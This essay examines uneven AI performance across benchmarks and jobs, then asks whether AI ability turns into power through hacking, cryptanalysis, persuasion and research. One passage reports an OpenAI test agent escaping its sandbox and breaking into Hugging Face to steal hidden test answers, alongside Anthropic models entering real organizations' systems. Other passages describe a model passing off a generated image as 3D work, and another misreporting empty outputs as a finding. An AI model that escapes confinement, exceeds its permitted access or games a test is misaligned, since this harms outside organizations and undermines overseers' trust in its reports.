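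*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that people infer too much from errors like these. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Nobody has a neutral way to list and weigh those goals, so a system can have a great deal of this capacity and still fail at something any child can do. A machine that works differently from a brain should also fail at different things. Critics of image classifiers used to argue that a network cannot have understood a photograph if a slight alteration makes it mistake the photograph for something else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody concludes people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions, though those mistakes might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't make them.

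The Go results support them. KataGo fails to recognize rings of stones, an absurd mistake by human standards, but it would still beat any professional who did not know how to exploit this. The mistake proves that KataGo lacks a concept human players have, and that no amount of success in ordinary games could have established that it had the concept.

The comparison to illusions fits a single odd error better than a pattern of errors. If a model does well on a hundred problems and badly on the same hundred with new numbers, the failure is evidence about the whole skill. *GSM-Symbolic* was such a test and counted against some 2024 models. It stopped counting against the leading models once their scores no longer fell when the numbers changed.

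Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as wary of inferring broad ability from a high score. Their caution is plainly right for the tiny networks that solve ARC-AGI puzzles, but too strong for mainstream language models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few of a new model's scores predict the others fairly well. Those predictions rely on how similar models have performed, so they may not hold for a system built in an unfamiliar way or a task unlike any in the benchmarks.

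How much a remaining weakness matters depends on who chooses the task. Large rings almost never arise in ordinary games of Go, so a player who studies with KataGo may never see it make this mistake, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can cause the mistake in most games.

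## Uneven performance in real work

KataGo's attackers deliberately searched for positions that it misjudged, but people at work can unknowingly give their software a task it does badly. A 2023 experiment measured the resulting harm and introduced the usual name for this unevenness, the "jagged technological frontier".

### Consultants with GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's non-managerial staff. They released the study as a working paper in September 2023 and published it in Organization Science in March 2026. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to write prompts.

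One assignment was to invent a product and plan its launch, in 18 smaller tasks. The researchers expected GPT-4 to do this well. Consultants who used it finished 12.2 percent more of the tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of about 40 percent higher quality.

The other assignment was a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to check a spreadsheet against interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with only 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with GPT-4. Most of the consultants with GPT-4 could have solved the case alone, so many of those who failed had probably accepted a wrong answer that looked right. The overview of prompting did not prevent this.

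Random assignment makes this strong evidence that GPT-4 caused both the gains and the losses. It does not show how common such losses are, because the researchers chose one task to suit the model and the other to make it fail. GPT-4 is also long obsolete. Today's models would probably solve that business case, but they could still have similar weaknesses elsewhere.

### One model on four kinds of work

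AI performance in real work is uneven, judging by the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The model solved 46 of the 50 physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take professionals several hours. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry. The Remote Labor Index, whose scores Scale Labs publishes, consists of real freelance projects.

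| Kind of work | Tasks that Opus 5.5 completed |
|---|---|
| Unpublished physics calculations | 92% |
| Banking, law and consulting | 73.5% |
| Professional tasks from 55 branches of industry | 43.4% |
| Freelance projects | 21.25% |

Some of the spread in scores comes from the tests' different standards for success. But a manager who knew only the physics score would have badly misjudged how much freelance work the model could take over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports gains in coding, science and long professional tasks, but describes it as far from able to substitute for the company's own researchers and engineers.

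Models that are strong on one of these tests tend to be strong on the others, as the correlations between benchmarks would suggest. Opus 5.5 is first on the freelance projects, second on the banking, law and consulting tasks, and joint second on the industry tasks. Strength in one field is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a model for another, though it doesn't reliably predict whether that model will do the job.

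### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the freelance test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The test's 240 projects come from professionals on the website Upwork and include a floor plan, an animated advertisement and a 3D model of an engagement ring. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

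When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. About 46 percent of the failures involved amateurish work and 36 percent incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Some of the failed work was inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in making sound effects and logos, writing reports and finding data.

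Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July 2026. By October, Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.83 percent, which means that both still failed on about four projects in five.

Nobody has found a simple rule for which four. The success rate does not fall for projects that take people longer. Models finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which a skilled person does quickly.

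Failures can also be hard to see. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older AI models' work matched those of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. To catch a fake like the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the project file in the right program and inspect it, which AI agents are still weak at.

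### Work inside one organization

Freelance projects come with a written brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements for an employee. All the tasks still counted as failures, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

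In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 percent of its runs returned nothing. Without noticing its mistake, it then reported the empty answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Newer models did not change the overall result a month later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the staff now partly automate it.

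### Models that run a shop

Running a business is a different test from a project with a deadline, because a shopkeeper's decisions affect one another for weeks. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and wrote to customers, while people filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks worth about $15.

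Later that year newer Claude models took over, with better records of costs and customers and a rule to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedures rather than the models. But when journalists at the Wall Street Journal got a similar machine for their newsroom, they tried to ruin it, as ordinary customers had not. They talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

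Andon Labs also simulates such a business in *Vending-Bench*, which allows repeated runs. In the first version, from early 2025, each player started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who played. In its worst run, though, Claude sold nothing and finished with $476. This variation matters because an owner with a single shop gets only one run.

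### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. To find the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve:

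chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes should succeed on 50 percent of 100-minute tasks, 35 percent of 200-minute tasks and 23 percent of 400-minute tasks.

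METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks, and to driving by a separate method.

| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
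| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a separate method | About 20 months |

Models could complete programming tasks that take people an hour or two, but they often failed at computer chores that take people a couple of minutes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks with a median human time of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73 percent of the tasks, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 percent.

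The size of the gap is a rough estimate. Several benchmarks didn't record how long people took, so METR estimated those times, and it assumed a value for β where only an overall score was available. The benchmarks also leave out most of what managers and nurses do. The comparison dates from July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, lists computer use among the model's greatest strengths.

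Even within software, the horizon is only an average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5, nearly every one would have shown mixed results. A user who knows only that a task takes people two hours can therefore estimate how often GPT-5 succeeds on tasks of that length, but not how likely it is to succeed on that particular task.

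These measurements also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the original set that take people one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. The set has since grown, but the models have also improved, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Ten abilities

Psychologists have tried to explain uneven human performance by breaking intelligence into parts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-supported of these schemes, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarizes a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores each of ten abilities out of 10.

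| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total treats abilities as interchangeable, so points in mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory. In a job, mathematical skill often can't make up for that, because an assistant who forgets every correction overnight will repeat the same mistakes the next day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalizes uneven abilities, which lowers GPT-5's result from 57 percent to about 24 percent.

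GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 on one. The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so evidence on the newest models has to come from other tests. Their reasoning about unfamiliar problems has improved greatly. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on the test's games, which come without instructions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reported that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent using the test-makers' software and 99.9 percent using OpenAI's, which gave it a better memory.

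Those two scores also show that, with suitable software, a model can keep notes and learn during a long task. But what Astra learned from the games was lost when the run ended. This is still far from the lasting memory Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, which would let a model remember a user's preferences unprompted, or a procedure it had learned the week before.

AI models have substantial skill in vision and hearing, but less than in their strongest areas. The top models in Scale Labs' rankings score about 55 percent on a test of intuitive visual reasoning and 60 percent on spoken conversation. Scale Labs also reports that Opus 5 completes 99.4 percent of a set of long software tasks.

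Retrieving memories includes not inventing them, and models have sometimes become worse at this. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 took first place on a broad intelligence index, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50 percent. This means that when the model could not answer a question correctly, it guessed half the time instead of admitting that it did not know.

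### Why a good average can be hard to use

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) analyzes how such unevenness affects users. He assumes that they know how good a model is on average but cannot see how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

In an invented example, an office gets equal numbers of two kinds of contract, which look alike to the staff. An AI model summarizes one kind correctly 99 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. A person needs 10 minutes to summarize either. A correct summary saves those 10 minutes, and a mistake that nobody catches wastes an hour.

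| How the office uses the model | Average minutes saved per contract |
|---|---|
| For every contract, unchecked | −4.35 |
| For every contract, with a 4-minute check that catches all mistakes | 3.95 |
| Only for the reliable kind, unchecked | 4.65 |
| For every contract, checking only the unreliable kind | 5.65 |

The model's average accuracy is 79.5 percent in every row. If the staff cannot tell which contracts the model handles reliably, they have to check everything or do without the model. If they can, they save more time by using it only on the reliable half than by using it on all the contracts and checking its work. Experience may also mislead them, because someone whose first ten contracts all happen to be of the reliable kind has a 90 percent chance of seeing no mistakes and may stop checking.

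Gans's own model places tasks along a line, where neighbouring tasks have similar answers. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known point on each side. At a position x between known points a and b, its expected squared error is

error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and it is 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8.

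Long gaps also take up more of the line, so more tasks fall into them. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, which average 5 metres. Someone crossing it spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who accepts spans of up to 6 metres would be misled by the average of 5. If the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is 1/(3λ), not the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

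A user who cannot see the gaps should adopt the AI only if the error they can tolerate is at least 1/(3λ). A somewhat better AI doesn't help a user whose tolerance is below that threshold, because they still won't use it. A user who can see the gaps benefits from any AI by using it only near the known points. Improving the AI shortens all the gaps in proportion. In the bridge example, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the long ones. In the office example, if both error rates were halved, unchecked use would now save 2.8 minutes per contract on average, but it would still lose 4 minutes on each contract of the unreliable kind.

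The model explains well why people may get little from an AI with excellent scores, and GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks look much like the hidden gaps it describes. It is weaker as a forecast that unevenness will last, because Gans assumes that new knowledge lands at random along the line, so the gaps keep their relative sizes. Real developers look for the longest gaps and aim training at them. Gans treats this as a separate kind of investment, one that makes coverage more regular.

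### Whether the profile is flattening

Whether performance became more even depends on how one measures the spread. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average score on the ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 5.7, and the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The spread grew slightly in absolute terms but nearly halved relative to the average. The scale also hides part of the spread because it stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, so later models that prove famous conjectures could not score higher.

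The same issue arises with METR's figures. If horizons of 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for computer use both double, the programming horizon is still 50 times as long, but the difference grows from 98 minutes to 196. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, which suggests that it will reach programming's current level. Driving was falling further behind on any measure. The software horizon was doubling every four months and the driving horizon every twenty, so the ratio between them was growing more than fivefold a year.

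Models have caught up very quickly in some weak areas. They went from scoring below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly solving it in about six months, and their success rate on freelance projects rose more than eightfold in a year. Tests of what models cannot yet do are bound to show catching up, though, because scores on them start low and can only rise, while scores in strong areas are already near 100 percent. Researchers then write new tests around whatever is still hard. The weaknesses known in 2025 have mostly shrunk, but this is only modest evidence that a model's abilities as a whole are becoming more even.

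### Why some work lags

Ease of checking, which the ARC Prize Foundation emphasized, explains much of the unevenness. A program can grade code or a proof, but judging a floor plan takes an expert with the right software. The AI judge used in place of an expert passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as it should have. A model trained on such a judge's grades would learn to produce attractive images of crude designs. METR likewise found that agents did much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

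But ease of checking cannot be the only cause. A program can easily verify whether an agent has changed a setting or booked a flight, yet computer use was far behind in 2025. Poor visual perception was partly to blame, since OSWorld had traced 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, agents did almost as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text. A lack of training data is another likely cause, because the internet holds vast amounts of finished code and prose but few recordings of people using office programs.

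Memory matters most in work that builds on earlier work. A model without lasting memory has to learn the house style from examples each time, whereas an employee learns it once. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics, but the model still produced a cluttered one. Poor visual judgment may explain this as much as the lack of memory does, and the test cannot separate the two.

AI has progressed more slowly in physical work than in anything else METR compared, but the only example is driving, which is unusual because a mistake can kill. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour and work that involves talking to clients. AI's success rate on the index would probably be lower if it included them.

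### When models, tools and users change together

The jump from 2.5 to 15.8 percent on the freelance projects may not be due to better models alone, because the Center for AI Safety also changed much else between the two tests. The 2025 agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized its work until it was good enough. Running a 2025 model with the 2026 tools would show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the tools. That distinction matters for judging whether the models themselves are becoming more general, though it hardly matters to a client who only wants the work done.

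People at work choose which tasks to delegate to a model. As they learn where it fails, they stop giving it those tasks, and its error rate falls even if the model stays the same. When a better model arrives, they give it harder tasks, so the error rate may stay level. A company therefore cannot tell from its records alone whether a model's performance has become more even or its users have become more careful about what they delegate.

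Random assignment, as in the consultants' experiment, solves this problem by taking the choice away from users. But such experiments are slow. The working paper on GPT-4 took thirty months to appear in a journal, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and updated it several times.

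## Evidence on whether ability becomes power

Cognitive ability alone does not typically give an AI control. For example, an AI that completes a freelance project earns money for whoever runs it and gains nothing itself. A strong model with internet access and a large budget may achieve more than a weak model with neither, mainly because of the access and budget. A fair comparison gives both models the same access, tools and budget, and measures how much control each one gains. Security researchers routinely run tests like this. Persuasion trials come close, but the evidence on science and money is more indirect.

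### Breaking into computers

To attack software, someone must find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at both that the company did not release it generally. It gave access to organizations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in that software first.

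The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old at the time. The first two rows come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two tests led by university researchers.

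| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 16 steps | 22 steps |
| Attempts that took over the whole network | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Known flaws in a browser component that gave the model full control of it (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Known flaws in widely used software that the model exploited (ExploitGym) | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

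The two models in each row worked under the same conditions, so the better model gained more control because of its greater ability, which is direct evidence against the power claim. AISI estimates that the simulated attack would take a person 20 hours. It also reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of its expert-level security tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

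However, the simulated networks were easy targets because they had no staff or software monitoring for intruders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but that nobody yet knows whether it could take over well-defended ones. ExploitGym also switched off some standard protections.

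AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time horizons to security by measuring the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure them well. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in 6 out of 10 attempts, and a second network, which no model had beaten before, in 3 out of 10.

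Models also got further through the attack when AISI let them generate more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that they would have got further still with a higher limit. Someone with a weaker model can therefore make up some of the difference by paying for more tokens.

### Where the security skill came from

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic attributes the model's skill at breaking into computers to training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, the company did not have to teach the model this skill, because it came with others that customers wanted. That would be a clear case of skill in one domain giving an AI power in another.

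Programming and exploiting software are closely related, though. Programmers spend much of their time working out why software fails, a model trained to repair code learns to look for mistakes in it, and an exploit is itself a program. Psychologists would call this near transfer. It is weak evidence that a model's skill would transfer between distant domains, such as from French literature to rocketry.

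AISI describes software engineering as related to security but broader, and found that the two advanced at almost the same pace. When it calculated METR's software horizon the same way as its own security horizon, the doubling time was 4.2 months for software and 4.7 for security. This pattern would appear if security skill came from general programming skill, but also if developers paid for training in both.

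Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. If Mythos Preview was equally far ahead in everything else, Anthropic's explanation is probably right, but a lead only in security would suggest special training. Training a second copy without any security material would settle the question, but only Anthropic could do that.

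Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit flaws, and Epoch AI found less clear evidence of a jump in the ability to find them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, so the organizations may have searched much harder. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on its heavily audited code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. So how much control a stronger model can gain also depends on what defenders have already fixed.

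### Weaknesses in encryption

Breaking encryption is an unusually direct test of whether thinking alone can produce power. The designers of a good system publish how it works and rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so an attacker can look for a shortcut without a laboratory or inside information.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results from Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The other was a new way to attack a deliberately reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

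On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so generations of human specialists had missed them. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

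The discovery shows that better thinking can produce knowledge that governments treat as urgent. That knowledge does not amount to control, because an attacker would still have to turn it into a practical attack and obtain something worth decrypting. People also decided what to do with it. The two companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and moved the replacement of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Any power from the discovery went first to them and the government, and it will shrink as other organizations switch to the new standards. But two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so others may well find them before everyone has switched.

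### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, explains that OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. It had loosened the usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. The agent got out of its supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test's hidden answers. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and found no sign that it had altered any public models.

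The disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own security tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found three cases in which a model had reached a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise and got in through common security weaknesses. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. The company found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

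Experts disagreed about whether the agent in the OpenAI case had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that it had not, because it did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to pass a test.

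How the agents got in matters more to the power claim than their motives. They used skill to enter systems that nobody had given them permission to enter. But their developers had supplied the computers, the instructions to attack something and, by mistake, a way out. Weak security at some targets also made entry much easier. One of the three Anthropic models involved was Claude Opus 4.7, so even a model below the company's best could do this. The agents' control was brief and limited, and no agent in the disclosed cases kept money or machines for itself.

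### Changing people's minds

Davis doubted that a clever machine could outsmart everyone who did not want to obey it. Persuasion trials test the more modest ability to change a stranger's opinion in a short conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The models shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation.

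| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The training method that worked used a second model, which the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the team had the main model write at least a dozen replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. Fine-tuning the main model on successful conversations had no clear effect.

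When the team held the rest of the training constant, using ten times as much computation increased persuasion by 1.83 points. At that rate, the 2.3 points that open models gained from persuasion training equal the effect of about an 18-fold increase in computation. With this training, a model of eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Persuasiveness in these models did not depend mainly on size, and a model could be persuasive without being generally capable.

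The commercial models fit this conclusion less well. Training for persuasion added little to them, perhaps because their replies to a given message varied less, which left the second model less to choose from. The largest gain in the table, between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, came from training that OpenAI has not described, and the experiments do not show that OpenAI was aiming at persuasion. So persuasion depends less on size than on what developers do after pretraining, but it could still be a by-product of training for something else. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found large differences between leading models, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

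The two sets of results are weaker evidence than they seem that hacking is more of a by-product than persuasion. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview supports that view, but nobody has published an experiment on hacking that compares the effects of model size and targeted training, as the persuasion trials did.

### Why AI out-argued expert debaters

A year later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the same group used a similar design to compare AI with skilled people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

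| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI won because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the team restricted it to human speed and length, it made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Each conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the slower side couldn't catch up by taking longer, contrary to Davis's view that a faster machine only saves time.

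The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were accurate. In the 2025 trials, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when its instructions emphasized facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent otherwise. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

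The 2026 trial also tested donations, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the advantage extends to actions, though this one cost participants at most £1.

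When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A shift of 1.9 points could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters, but reaching them is hard. The study's participants were paid volunteers, whereas voters can ignore a message and online platforms can block its sender. Much real influence also comes from friends, colleagues and employers, as Lee argued, and these trials involved only strangers.

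### Choosing AI experiments

Research could turn ability into power by producing better technology, including better AI, which is the route that Bostrom's seed AI takes.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can choose good experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model or a human expert designed each experiment and drew conclusions from it. The same coding agent did all the programming, to separate judgment about what to try from speed at writing code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

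The result counts against the idea that research judgment is unwritten knowledge that only people acquire. It also qualifies Chandra and colleagues' impression that agents proposed dull problems in physics. In *TasteVal* the researchers had already chosen the problem, and the model only had to decide what to try next. This is compatible with Anthropic's view that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its researchers, because choosing the next experiment is only part of their job.

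Better judgment gets more out of each chip but does not provide any chips. A 2.3-fold efficiency gain is equivalent to 2.3 times the computation, so a laboratory with ten times as many chips could still get further with human experts in charge. But if efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold in a year and outweigh that advantage. In either case, the owner of the chips decides which experiments to run. AI companies have a strong incentive to approve an AI's experiments, since they own the computers and profit from the results.

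### Laboratory biology

Biology is a test of whether knowledge is enough for work that also requires manual skill. Models do very well on written tasks. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, expert virologists correctly answered 22 percent of practical questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent. In a small trial that Anthropic reported the same year, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet.

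In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. Of those with models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

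So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though chance could explain the difference. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models hindered people, to 2.6. Newer models may help more than those tested.

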